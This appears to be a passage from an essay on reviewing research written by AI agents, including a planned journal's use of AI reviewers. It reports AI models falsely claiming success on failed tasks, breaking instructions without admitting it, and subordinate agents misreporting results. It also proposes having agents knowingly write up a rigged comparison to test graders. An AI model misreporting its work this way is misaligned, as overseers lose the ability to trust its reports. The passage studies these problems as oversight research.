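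The way people ask an AI for a report can greatly affect how often it falsely claims success. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models had to report on tasks that had already failed. Across 3,600 responses, they falsely claimed success 22.8% of the time under ordinary instructions and 9.3% of the time when told to be transparent. The rate fell to 0.8% when they had to report the evidence in a structured format. But these failures were known, and an AI author may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

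OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove the incentive to hide faults. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. The training rewarded the report only for honesty, and an admission never lowered the reward for the answer. A conference would apply the same principle by keeping sealed lists out of its decisions.

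In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations it failed to admit would be higher. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of the violations. OpenAI found that nearly all the failures to confess came from confusion, such as the model not noticing its mistake. An AI author's sealed list could therefore be candid but incomplete, like a human author's.

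Other evidence is more favourable to AI authors. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. Subordinate agents did misreport results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

A grader could ask an AI author for a structured list of weaknesses and compare it with the logs. Software can do part of this. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces a paper's numbers to the experiments that produced them, and people agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it could certify only about a quarter of the papers' numbers, and most of the uncertified numbers that people checked were also traceable. People would still have to examine the rest. The AI reviewer should also run on a different model from the author, so that the two are less likely to share mistakes.

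AI authors also let graders plant a flaw in the research itself instead of in a finished paper. Graders could tell an agent to try 200 settings for its own method and five for the competing method, then write up the comparison as if it were fair. The whole paper would then be consistent with the flaw, and the graders would know exactly what was wrong. They would have to keep such papers out of the scientific literature.

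### How one journal plans to use AI reviewers

The planned Alignment journal intends to let AI help with review while people make the decisions. Before a paper goes to reviewers, an AI tool would look for problems that an editor can easily verify. If the tool proved accurate, the journal might later return flagged papers to their authors automatically, with an explanation and an invitation to resubmit. Limiting the tool to problems that editors can easily check should keep false alarms manageable, but it leaves harder judgments about a paper's main claims to human reviewers.

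The journal may also buy specialised AI reviews, at about $30 each. Human reviewers would see these only after submitting their own first reports, so that the AI's opinion doesn't influence what they look for. However, reviewers could still consult chatbots themselves, because the journal considers a ban impractical. Two reviewers who both consult the same model before writing their first reports may be much less independent than they appear.

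Its editors also want to try giving reviewers private AI feedback on draft reports. The editors expect few submissions at first, so they could check the feedback by hand before passing it on.

A note added to the plan mentions *Mirror*, a fully automated journal of research on language models by language models. If *Mirror* also uses AI reviewers, a flaw that AI authors and reviewers both tend to overlook could be published without any person having had a chance to notice it.

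The Alignment journal could collect useful evidence on this problem with little effort. It could ask authors for a sealed list at submission, then compare the list with the reviewers' first reports and the AI review. It could also ask for the logs when AI did much of the research. A small journal would need years to collect enough core flaws to estimate recall precisely, but even a few dozen papers could show whether AI reviewers tend to miss different kinds of flaws when the author is also an AI.
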